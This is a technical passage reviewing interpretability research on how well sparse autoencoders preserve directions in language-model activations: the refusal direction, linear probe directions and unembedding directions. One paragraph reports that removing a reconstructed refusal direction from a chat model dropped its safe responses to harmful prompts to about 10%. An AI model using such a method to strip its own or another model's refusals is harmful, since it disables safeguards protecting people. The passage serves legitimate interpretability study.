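Galichin and colleagues also studied the refusal direction, at layer 15 of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They selected the latents whose average values rose most on harmful prompts, then fitted a sum of their decoder directions to r, allowing only positive weights. The cosine between the fitted vector and r was 0.30 with 8 latents and 0.51 with 64. The relative squared error with 64 latents was 0.738, close to the 1 − 0.51² = 0.74 expected when the fitted vector has the best possible length.

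When the researchers selected latents using the base model's activations on the same prompts, 64 latents reached a cosine of only 0.34. Just 5 of the 64 appeared in both selections. They conclude that chat training changed when existing features activate, so that features already in the web-text dictionary came to signal refusal.

A cosine of 0.51 doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE loses much of the refusal direction, because this test is stricter than rebuilding the direction from full reconstructions. It uses at most 64 latents and leaves out those that fire more on harmless prompts. In Kissane and colleagues' chat SAE, the third most important latent fired more on harmless prompts. The full difference r̂ can use all the latents, with either sign, and could be much closer to r.

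The missing part of the direction also mattered less for one intervention than expected from the cosine similarity. Removing the 64-latent reconstruction from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, similar to the effect of removing the true direction.

### Feeding the direction itself into an SAE

An SAE is nonlinear, so its reconstruction of a difference generally isn't the difference between two reconstructions. Skipping the prompts and putting r directly into the SAE can therefore go badly wrong, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior, and they often compute it as a difference in means. Mayne and colleagues put steering vectors for seven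 behaviors, including refusal, into a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

All seven vectors were much shorter than ordinary activations, so the encoder's bias largely determined which latents fired. The researchers confirmed this by encoding a vector of zeros, whose two strongest latents had values of 89.1 and 35.9. The same two latents were strongest for the refusal vector, with values of 101.8 and 41.4, and for the vectors of the other six behaviors. The output therefore reflected the bias much more than it reflected refusal.

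Rescaling the steering vector to an ordinary length still leaves it unlike anything in the SAE's training data. Ordinary activations share a large component whatever the prompt, and the encoder's bias compensates for it. For the strongest latent above, this component contributes a large negative amount and the bias is +86.2, so the two roughly cancel. Subtracting harmless activations from harmful ones removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the bias.

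SAE latents also can't be negative. A difference in means should have a negative coefficient for any latent that fires more on the subtracted prompts. For refusal, 47 of the 100 latents whose average values differed most between the two sets of prompts fired more on the subtracted set. When the vector goes into the SAE, the encoder can't represent these negative coefficients and may activate unrelated latents instead. In the researchers' main example, a vector for willingness to accept correction, one latent fired mainly on the subtracted prompts. The SAE set it to zero and activated another latent, which hardly fired on either set but whose direction had a cosine of −0.82 with the first latent's.

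Encoding the prompts first and subtracting afterwards, as Kissane and colleagues did, avoids both problems, because the SAE receives only real activations and the differences can have either sign. Mayne and colleagues propose the same approach but warn that using two reconstructions per difference could increase the effect of SAE error. Subtracting could also reduce that effect, since any error common to both classes cancels. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses the approach for one of its baselines, which it builds from the largest positive and negative differences between average latent values.

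Another option is to train the SAE on differences, so that a difference is no longer an unusual input. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, paired activations from two datasets, subtracted one from the other, and trained SAEs on the results. Each SAE had only 16 latents, with about 4 active at a time, and no decoder bias, so every reconstruction was just a weighted sum of decoder directions. The latents still couldn't be negative, but the datasets were always subtracted in the same order, so the decoder could learn directions with the right signs. However, each SAE was trained only on differences between two particular datasets, unlike the general-purpose SAE that Mayne and colleagues used.

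## Probe directions that the model does not use

A probe can give a large weight to a component that hardly varies. An SAE that damages this component can then make a frozen probe worse, even if the model doesn't use the component. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show how this happens with the simplest kind of linear probe. In both models they tested, the probe that best fitted the data pointed in a direction with almost no effect on the model's output.

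### The weight on each principal component

The probes in this study are linear regressions, which predict a number such as a person's year of birth. Ordinary least squares (OLS) minimises only the squared error on the training data, while ridge regression adds a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights.

To see which directions each method favors, subtract the means from the activations and the target, and write each activation as coordinates along the principal components. These coordinates are uncorrelated across the training data, so the best weight on one component doesn't depend on the weights on the others. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of activation j along one component, and fⱼ the target value for that activation. The weight w on the component minimises

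Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

The derivative with respect to w is zero when w(Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ. Dividing both sides by the number of examples n gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target and σ² is its variance. For OLS, λ is zero.

Even when a component has no real relation to the target, chance typically produces a sample covariance of about σσ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. The OLS weight is then about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With 8,000 examples and a target of variance 1, chance typically gives a weight of about 0.006 to a component with variance 4 and about 1.1 to one with variance 0.0001. Both components have the same tiny effect on the predictions, which depend on the weight times the coordinate, but the low-variance component can dominate the probe's direction.

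Ridge regression prevents this because the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so components with variance far below λ/n lose almost all their weight.

### Interventions in two models

Shai and colleagues had trained the first model, a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations, in 2024 on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next token as well as possible, a model must track the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Emneby and colleagues trained probes to estimate these probabilities from the activations, using every possible sequence of one to eight tokens. They then changed the activations so that a probe would output different probabilities, and compared the model's output with the correct prediction for those probabilities.

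The second model was Llama-2-7B. The researchers gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained probes to read the birth year from the 4,096-dimensional activation at layer 8, on the last token of the name. To test a direction, they replaced one person's coordinate along it with a second person's. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the decade the model then predicted and the second person's true decade, with decades numbered from 0 to 9.

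For comparison, they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent on the results of such interventions. They trained ridge probes with a range of penalties and selected the probe with the lowest intervention loss.

| Model | Direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
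| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

(In the toy transformer, each method finds a plane rather than a single direction, and the angle is the larger of the two between the planes.)

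In Llama, the OLS probe has the lowest error of the three on its own training data, but intervening along it leaves the loss at 13.7, the same as no intervention. The ridge and DAS directions roughly halve the loss, but a loss of 6.4 still means a typical miss of two and a half decades, so neither fully controls the predicted year.

Testing the probes on held-out data reveals the problem in Llama but not in the toy transformer. When the researchers trained the Llama probes on 80% of the prompts, the OLS error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge error was 0.27 and 0.28. In the toy transformer, the OLS error on held-out sequences was about a tenth of the ridge error (0.00043 against 0.0049). Intervening along the OLS direction still had almost no effect, so good prediction on new data doesn't show that the model uses a direction.

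The toy example is extreme because a single component, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. Variation that small could be rounding error. In Llama, the weight was spread over many components, each with little effect on the output. To check whether a combination of them might matter, the researchers ran DAS within the span of the 100 components with the largest OLS weights. DAS found no direction that changed the predicted decade, but those components held only 35% of the squared weight.

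Two people's activations differ much less along the OLS direction than along the ridge direction, so swapping the OLS coordinate moves the activation less than a thirteenth as far as swapping the ridge coordinate. The OLS swap is a fair test of whether the model uses the variation that normally occurs along the OLS direction. It doesn't show that a larger disturbance would be harmless, and an SAE's error can be larger than the normal variation.

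### Chance or unused information

Chance covariance probably explains only part of the Llama result. Of the 4,096 components, 120 had a covariance with birth year more than three standard errors from zero, while chance alone would produce only about 11.

The probe errors also suggest that the components contain more information about birth year than the ridge probe uses. For normally distributed data, a regression with d weights and n examples should have a training error of about E(1 − d/n) and a held-out error of about E/(1 − d/n), where E is the error of the best linear probe with unlimited data. Setting E to 0.137 reproduces all three OLS errors, which are a training error of 0.067 with 8,000 prompts, and a training error of 0.05 and a held-out error of 0.38 with the 80% split. This value of E is about half of the ridge probe's error. The extra information seems to be in the components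 that the ridge penalty suppresses, but each carries so little of it that 8,000 prompts aren't enough to find the right weights.

This makes it harder to dismiss a low-variance direction as noise. More data would remove the chance covariance and might produce an excellent probe, but the probe could still read information that the model doesn't use, as in the toy transformer.

### How the probe changes the apparent SAE error

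Emneby and colleagues didn't study SAEs, so the consequences for SAE evaluation are an inference from their formula. Suppose a target with variance 1 depends on two principal components. Component A has variance 4 and covariance 1.6 with the target, and component B has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.002. The OLS weights are 1.6/4 = 0.4 for A and 0.002/0.0001 = 20 for B. With a ridge penalty of λ/n = 0.01, the weights become 1.6/4.01 = 0.40 and 0.002/0.0101 = 0.20.

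Now suppose that an SAE adds independent error with a variance of 0.01 along each component. Together, the two errors are only 0.5% of the variance of A and B. The error in a probe's reading has a variance of 0.01 times the sum of its squared weights:

| | OLS probe | Ridge probe |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weight on B | 20 | 0.20 |
| Squared error on original activations | 0.32 | 0.36 |
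| Error variance added by the SAE | 4.0 | 0.002 |
| Directional FVU along the weight vector | 588% | 0.3% |

The same reconstruction appears to cause severe damage when measured with one probe and none when measured with the other. The OLS probe looks slightly better on the original activations, and held-out data wouldn't reveal a problem if B really did covary with the target.

Refitting the OLS probe on the reconstructions gives a squared error of 0.36, compared with 4.32 for the frozen probe. The SAE's error raises the variance of B from 0.0001 to 0.0101 without changing its covariance with the target, so the new weight on B is 0.20. The same calculation gives a weight of 0.40 on A. Independent noise in the activations thus acts like a ridge penalty. Lost information accounts for only 0.04 of the frozen probe's squared error, and nearly all of its failure comes from applying a weight of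 20 to a coordinate that is now mostly noise.

The example depends on the SAE adding 100 times more error along B than B's own variance. If the SAE simply replaced B with its mean, the directional FVU along B would be 100% and the OLS probe's error would rise by only 0.04. More generally, if the errors along different components are uncorrelated, the error variance added to an OLS probe's reading is

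σ_f² × [ρ₁² FVU(v₁) + ρ₂² FVU(v₂) + …]

where ρᵢ is the correlation between component i and the target. The total FVU weights each component by its variance share, but an OLS probe weights it by its squared correlation with the target, however small its variance. A serious failure along a weakly correlated component requires a directional FVU far above 100%. This could happen in a trained SAE, because its decoder directions don't follow the principal components and errors in large components can spill into small ones. Without measurements of the error on each component, we can't tell how often it does.

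A simple precaution is to repeat a frozen-probe test with several ridge penalties. If the loss appears only with very weak penalties, it comes from low-variance components, and intervening on those components can show whether the model uses them. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its intervention results from the start. Anyone who plans to use a particular probe as a monitor still needs to know how it performs on reconstructions, whether or not the model uses its direction.

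### Weight vectors and patterns

A probe's weight vector shows how to read a concept from activations but doesn't show how activations change with the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the difference with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel contains a signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only d. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s exactly, so the best weight vector is (1, −1). The second channel's weight has the same magnitude as the first's, although the second channel contains none of the signal.

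Haufe and colleagues call the direction in which the signal appears in the data its activation pattern, which is (1, 0) in this example. For a probe with a single weight vector w, the pattern is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For an OLS probe, the pattern is proportional to the list of covariances between each coordinate and the target. If the target is a yes-or-no label, this is the difference-in-means direction. The covariances aren't divided by the variances, so a tiny component can't dominate the pattern. In the example with A and B, the OLS and ridge weight vectors are 62° apart, but both patterns point almost exactly along A.

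In language models, the angle between a probe's weight vector and its pattern can be even wider than the 63° that Kazei measured. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 logistic-regression probes on activations recorded while two models reasoned step by step. The probes predicted whether copying an activation into a run without written reasoning would produce the right answer. The median cosine between weight vector and pattern was 0.30 (about 73°) in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 (about 77°) in Qwen 2.5 7B. The patterns had almost the same directions as the differences in means (median cosine 0.99). They were also more stable than the weight vectors when the probes were retrained on different subsets of the questions.

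For applying an existing probe to reconstructions, the weight vector w is the right direction for measuring SAE error, because w·e is exactly the error in the probe's reading. The pattern is more relevant for testing whether the SAE preserves the way activations change with a concept, for example before steering the model with the reconstructed direction.

But an SAE can lose the concept and still have a low directional FVU along the pattern, because unrelated variation can lie along the same direction. In the brain-recording example, suppose that s has a variance of 1 and d a variance of 99, and that an SAE returns d in both channels but loses s completely. Its directional FVU is 100% along the weight vector but only 1% along the pattern, because d accounts for nearly all the variance of the first channel. A better test is to recompute each channel's covariance with the concept from the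 reconstructions and compare it with the original. Here the covariances fall from (1, 0) to (0, 0). For a yes-or-no concept, this means comparing mean differences, as Kissane and colleagues did for refusal.

A probe direction can also have little variance without being an artefact. In the example, the weight vector's direction accounts for only 0.25% of the total variance, but it is the only direction that isolates s, and a model could use it by subtracting one channel from the other.

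### Classifiers and high-variance directions

Emneby and colleagues' theory covers regression on continuous targets, but most probes in interpretability research are classifiers. They tested only one language model, and they don't prove that ridge regression finds the directions a model uses or that those directions have high variance.

Experiments with classifiers show a similar but milder gap. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a series of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models. The series resembles a ridge sweep, running from a discriminant that corrects for the variance within each class to the plain difference in means. To compare steering fairly, they adjusted the steering strength for each direction so that all directions changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

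Detection was best fairly close to the discriminant, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while steering was strongest closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the directions near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. They still had some effect, perhaps because the probes already included some regularisation. The gap also depended on the prompts, and with a different prompt format the same setting steered one of the three models better than the difference in means did.

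Two directions can detect a concept about equally well but differ in how much they influence the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared linear probes with differences in means across hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 chat models. The average AUROC for detection was 0.940 for probes and 0.942 for differences in means. On a scale from 0 to 2, the steering score was 0.098 for probes and 0.239 for differences in means.

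Regularisation doesn't turn a weight vector into a pattern. In a simulation with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues found that the weight vectors' correlation with the signal's true pattern was 0.44 without regularisation and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. For patterns computed from the same probes, it was at least 0.96. The ridge formula approaches the pattern only when the penalty strength λ is very large, because the variance in the divisor then stops mattering and each weight becomes proportional to the covariance.

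Increasing the penalty beyond its best value turns the ridge direction away from the DAS direction again, because chance covariance is largest along the components with the most variance. In Llama-2-7B, the top principal component has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the best ridge direction. With 8,000 prompts, its covariance with birth year would typically be about 1.8 by chance. A component with a variance of 4 can't have a covariance with birth year above 2, even if it predicts birth year perfectly. The best ridge direction has little weight on the top component.

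A difference in means estimated from too few examples can have the same problem. Sadeghi and Becker found that Gemma's difference in means had a large component that helped with neither detection nor steering. If such a component lies along PC1, which SAEs often reconstruct almost perfectly, the directional FVU along the difference in means will be small even when the SAE has lost the concept.

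## Error along the unembedding directions

Finding out whether a model uses a probe direction requires an intervention. For the unembedding directions at the last layer, the model's weights are enough to show this, because the model computes every token's score from these directions. These directions act as frozen probes built into the model, and an SAE's error along them changes the predictions directly.

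### From error to token scores

Let x be the residual stream after the last layer, and let u_t be the unembedding vector of token t. The model divides x by a scale s and takes the dot product with u_t:

score_t = u_t·x / s

In models that use RMSNorm, s is the root mean square of the entries of x, so it is proportional to the length of x. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average entry before computing s. Both usually include learned constants, which one can absorb into u_t. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum to get probabilities.

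If an SAE replaces x by x̂ = x − e and the scale stays about the same, the score of token t changes by −u_t·e/s. A change common to all tokens cancels in the softmax, so only differences between tokens count. For tokens A and B:

change in score gap ≈ −(u_A − u_B)·e / s

The gap is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. With a gap of 3, for example, the model assigns A about 20 times the probability of B.

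Suppose the activation has 2,304 dimensions, the error has length 10, and the scaled difference vector (u_A − u_B)/s has length 1.5. If the error is spread evenly over all directions, its component along the difference vector is typically 10/√2,304, or 0.21, and the gap moves by about 0.3. The odds of 20 to 1 then end up between 15 and 27 to 1. If the squared error is still 100 but a tenth of it lies along the difference vector, the component is 10 × √0.1, or 3.2, and the gap moves by about 4.7. If the gap falls by that much, B becomes nearly six times as likely as A.

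The approximation leaves out the change in scale. If ŝ is the scale of the reconstruction, the exact new gap is

(s/ŝ) × (old gap − (u_A − u_B)·e/s)

An SAE that returned 0.9x for every x would therefore do no harm at the last layer of a model with RMSNorm, because the normalisation would undo the shrinkage. The Gemma 4 models also compress large scores with a soft cap, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Readout Prism*, so a shift common to all scores no longer cancels exactly.

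### Token directions at middle layers

Most of the SAEs in the earlier sections reconstruct middle layers, where the activation's component along u_t does not directly determine the logit of token t, because later layers transform the activation first. The oldest workaround is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to a middle-layer activation, skipping the remaining layers. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, first passes the activation through a map fitted on text to approximate the remaining layers.

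If the map multiplies activations by a matrix T, the error shifts the score of token t by −u_t·(Te)/s. The token's direction at that layer is then Tᵀu_t, which depends on how T was fitted. He et al. fitted Jacobian lenses, a recent variant, to Ministral-3-8B on English and on Chinese text. At one layer, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, even on identical activations. Two lenses fitted on the same language differed on at most 10% of prompts at that layer. An SAE's error could therefore be large along a token's direction under one lens and small under another. Running the later layers avoids the choice of lens (see "How much the direction of the error changes the model's output").

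### Directions the output layer barely reads

The unembedding matrix also defines a set of perpendicular directions, its singular vectors, ordered by how much a step of length 1 along each changes the token scores, measured by the sum of the squared changes. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in GPT-2 small this effect drops almost to zero around the 755th of the 768 directions. An error along the last dozen directions therefore barely changes any token score through the dot product.

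Error in these last directions can still change the model's confidence through the scale s. Stolfo and colleagues studied a few neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, that have unusually large output weights but write almost entirely into these directions. When such a neuron makes the activation longer, s grows and all the score gaps shrink together. The ranking of the tokens stays nearly the same, but the probabilities become more even.

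To test this mechanism, the researchers fixed each of six entropy neurons at its average value over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in next-token loss. They then repeated the test with the normalisation scale held constant. This removed a substantial part of the effect for the entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA2 families.

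An SAE makes the model overconfident when it loses the part of the activation that is orthogonal to every token's unembedding direction u_t. Suppose that this part holds 36% of the activation's squared length, and the SAE drops all of it but copies the rest exactly. The reconstruction has 0.8 times the original length. The final normalization rescales it to the usual length, which increases every gap between token scores by a factor of 1.25. Odds of 20 to 1 become about 42 to 1, even though the error e satisfies u_t·e = 0 for every token.

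Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found another use for such directions in the LLaMA2 models. He calls the last 5% of the unembedding's singular directions, which barely affect the output, "dark" (256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model). In that model, the first token has a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the dark directions and closely matches the massive activations behind PC1. Attention heads with nothing useful to read attend to this token, and because its vector is dark, what they copy from it should interfere little with the prediction. Much of the largest principal component in these models therefore probably lies in directions that the unembedding barely reads.

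Removing the dark components after an early layer raised the next-token loss sharply. When Cancedda instead exchanged them between texts at the same position, the loss no longer rose sharply. The exchange changed the activation of every token except the first, which has the same activation in every text. The dark directions therefore matter mainly because of the first token. This need not conflict with the findings on entropy neurons, because the exchange would leave the typical length of an activation, and so the typical scale, about the same.

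When the dark directions were kept, removing the next 25% of the singular directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. A direction's direct effect on the scores is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE can drop it without much harm to the model.

At the opposite end of the ordering, one singular direction has a far larger effect than the rest. Cancedda found that it mostly reflects how common a token is. Error along this direction doesn't cancel in the softmax, because it raises or lowers the logits of common tokens relative to rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues found last-layer neurons that make this kind of adjustment, moving the prediction toward or away from overall token frequencies.

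### Frequently active latents at the last layer

Directions that the unembedding barely reads can hold much of an activation's length, so training an SAE on squared error favors reconstructing them well. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and colleagues looked for latents that reconstruct these directions in the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and this SAE has 16,384 latents in total.

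For each latent, they measured how much of its encoder vector lies in the last ten singular directions of the unembedding. Only 0.4% of latents had more than a fifth of their length there. Three quarters of these were dense, and those dense ones made up 40% of all the dense latents in the SAE. Dense latents that reconstruct PC1 are a separate group. A fifth of the length is a low threshold, only 4% of the squared length, but a random direction would have about 0.4%. The encoder vector shows which part of the activation a latent responds to, but not how accurately the SAE reconstructs that part.

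The dense latents reflect something in the activations and aren't just a by-product of training. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace that the dense latents span and trained a new SAE on what was left, far fewer dense latents appeared. Removing the subspace spanned by the same number of other latents didn't have this effect.

The researchers then tested whether the latents aligned with the last ten directions affect confidence. They removed the information along each latent's decoder direction from the activations and measured the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. For some of these latents, this changed the entropy far more than it did for 50 randomly chosen latents. The activity of one pair with nearly opposite directions closely tracked the entropy of the model's output, and removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy. The change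 was much smaller when the normalisation scale was frozen. This matches the formula for the exact gap, in which a shorter activation means a smaller s and larger gaps.

Removing other latents in the group barely changed entropy. The researchers speculate that these latents may carry other internal signals, such as the one that attracts attention to the first token. That would make them hard to assess at layer 25, because no later attention heads could use those signals.

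A different set of latents at layer 25 acts strongly on the token scores, and these latents concern the next token rather than the one the model has just read. Sun and colleagues took the dot product of each decoder direction with every unembedding vector and listed the 100 tokens it raised most and the 100 it lowered most. For 114 latents, at least 90% of the tokens in one of the lists began with the same character. Of these latents, 21 were dense, about a fifth of all dense latents. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 tokens began with R. Others were more specific and much rarer, such as one for tokens beginning with "br" that was active on 0.6% of tokens.

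Errors along different token directions aren't independent. If the SAE gets the value of the R latent wrong by Δ, the score of each token t changes by Δ(u_t·d)/s, where d is the latent's decoder direction. This shifts the scores of many tokens together. The error nearly cancels in the difference between the scores of two words that begin with R, but not in the difference between "red" and "blue".

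### Measuring error with the unembedding

Squared error also counts error in directions that affect no score. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary lengths and angles have no special meaning here, because the model's predictions don't determine them. Multiplying every normalised final activation by an invertible matrix, and every unembedding vector by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, leaves all the dot products and therefore the predictions unchanged.

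The same freedom affects the FVU. Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and an SAE has a directional FVU of 50% on the first and 1% on the second. The total FVU is 25.5%. Now multiply the second coordinate by 10 in every activation and reconstruction, and divide it by 10 in every unembedding vector. All the token scores are unchanged, but the total FVU is now 1.5%. By contrast, the directional FVU along the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors stays the same, because the rescaled vectors give the same dot products. (Before normalisation there is less freedom, since stretching the residual stream would change the scale s.)

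Park and colleagues propose to choose a geometry in which concepts that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular. A word can be English or French and also male or female, for example, so the directions for language and gender should be perpendicular. They call an inner product with this property causal. To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept reveals almost nothing about the value of the other. This narrows the options but leaves one free number per dimension, and they have no principle for choosing these numbers. Setting them all to 1 gives

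⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

for two unembedding directions a and b, where Cov(u) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This is the same as whitening the unembedding vectors.

The researchers tested it on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". For every concept but one, the differences within pairs pointed in a similar direction. The directions for most concepts were nearly perpendicular to each other, except within groups of related concepts. Adding the matching activation direction for gender to the final activation raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but didn't change the odds of "King" over "king".

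Activations require the matching measure, which gives an SAE's error e a squared length of eᵀ Cov(u) e. Divided by s², this is the variance of the score shift u_t·e/s across the vocabulary. Shifts common to all tokens add nothing to it, nor do errors in directions to which the unembedding is insensitive. Excluding these errors makes the proposed measure attractive for SAE evaluation, but it is also a weakness, because the measure would not detect the loss of an entropy direction, which changes the predictions only through s.

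It also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, however unlikely the token is in context. For small errors, the KL divergence between the original and new predictions is about half the variance of u_t·e/s across tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The matrix that defines this variance is the Fisher information, which is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under those probabilities. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) derives it for the last layer. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) extends it to earlier layers and reports that it predicts how small changes to an activation alter the output.

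The choice of weights can reverse which of two errors looks worse. Suppose the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, about the size of Gemma-2-2B's, and only A and B are plausible in the context, with equal probability. One error lowers A's score by 2.37, raises B's by the same amount, and affects nothing else. Another shifts every token's score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.22. These produce the gap changes of 4.7 and 0.3 from the earlier example. The variance over the vocabulary is about 0.00004 for the first error and 0.05 for the second, so the second is about a thousand times worse by the causal measure. But the first is worse by KL divergence, which is 1.7 for the first and averages only 0.012 for the second.

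The evidence for the causal inner product is also weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques this paper and its follow-up, applied the same whitening to other sets of words in Gemma-2B. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect them to point the opposite way. Categories made of random words were also nearly perpendicular, as were categories in an untrained unembedding matrix. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and whitening brings the vectors even closer to perpendicular. The perpendicular concepts in LLaMA-2 are therefore poor evidence that this is the right geometry, though the critique doesn't undermine the intervention on "king" and "queen".

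In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on about 186,000 of Gemma-2-2B's unembedding vectors. With whitening, the latents grouped tokens by meaning, such as city names or royal titles. Without whitening, the researchers saw no coherent meaning in the latents. They judged this by inspecting examples and didn't measure it.

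Whitening is one way to get meaningful latents from an unembedding matrix, but He et al. got them without it. They centred the unembedding vectors, scaled them to equal length, and added a penalty for errors in the top token's score. Using eight latents per word sense in Qwen3.5-2B, they could tell which sense of an ambiguous word a context called for with 89.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 40.8% when they shuffled the training labels.

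### A missing measurement

No published study seems to report an activation SAE's error along each token's unembedding direction. Engels and colleagues broke the error down by the token the model was reading, not by the tokens whose scores the error would change. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out that minimising squared error needn't preserve distances in the geometry of the model's predictions. They define that geometry with the Fisher information but don't compute it, and leave its use in SAE training to future work.

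The closest measurement to the missing one is the reverse case, in which He et al. kept the activations exact and replaced the unembedding vectors with SAE reconstructions. If r is the error in a token's unembedding vector, the token's score is off by r·x/s, whereas an activation SAE's error e would shift it by u_t·e/s. They tested 8,009 score gaps between tokens in six models. The median error was 10% of the gap, and the reconstruction favoured the wrong token in 7.4% of cases. The gap was off by 0.69 on average, but by more than 2.34 in the worst 5% of cases. These SAEs could use up to 256 latents for each vector, several times as many as most activation SAEs use per token.

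Total error was a poor guide to these results. In another model, Gemma-4-E2B, the reconstructed unembedding matrix kept most of the original's variance, but the model's top token stayed the same on only 33% of activations. He and colleagues note that equal-sized errors in two unembedding vectors can change the scores by different amounts, depending on how each error lines up with the activation. The same must hold for errors in activations, but we can't assume that the 33% figure applies to them.

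Measuring an activation SAE's error this way would be easy for Gemma-2-2B, because it requires only the model's public weights and the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25. At each position in a text, one would take the model's few most likely tokens, compute (u_A − u_B)·e/s for each pair, and compare its size with the value for an evenly spread error, ‖u_A − u_B‖‖e‖/(s√2,304). A typical ratio well above 1 would mean that the SAE's error is concentrated in directions that change predictions. The latents for first letters give some reason to expect the SAE to preserve differences between large groups of tokens. It may be worse at preserving differences between close alternatives, such as two names that begin with the same letter, because rarely needed distinctions contribute little to the variance.

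## How much the direction of the error changes the model's output

To measure how an error at a middle layer affects the output, researchers have to run the later layers with the error in place, because the effect can't be calculated from the unembedding weights alone. In March 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee did this to test whether an SAE's errors damage the output more than random errors of the same size.

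He used GPT-2 small and a public set of SAEs for its residual stream, each with 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. On 2 million tokens of text, he replaced all the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and recorded the model's predictions. He then replaced each activation x with a random point at the same distance from x as the reconstruction x̂, so the two errors differed only in direction.

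He measured the damage by the KL divergence between the original prediction P and the new prediction Q:

KL = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary. It is zero when the predictions are identical, and it grows when Q gives a low probability to tokens that are likely under P. If P is split evenly between two tokens and Q is split 90 to 10, the KL divergence is 0.51. Next-token loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it can stay the same while the probabilities of all the other tokens change.

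Depending on the layer, the SAE reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did. They also raised the next-token loss two to four times as much.

When Gurnee rescaled x to the length of its reconstruction x̂ but kept the direction of x, the KL divergence was almost zero, so shrinkage didn't cause the damage to the model's output. Stretching x̂ to the length of x made the damage slightly worse.

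Another possible cause was that an SAE makes related errors on neighbouring tokens, which could build up as later layers combine information across the text. The random errors were independent, so they would tend to cancel. To test this, Gurnee applied the errors only at the 32nd token in each of 16,000 texts. Both kinds of error did less damage, but the SAE's error still did more than twice as much as the random one at that token and the next. The only exception was the next token when he made the change at the last layer.

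The gap varied a lot between tokens. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random errors. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random error, but many did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too. Rare tokens did not have larger gaps than common ones.

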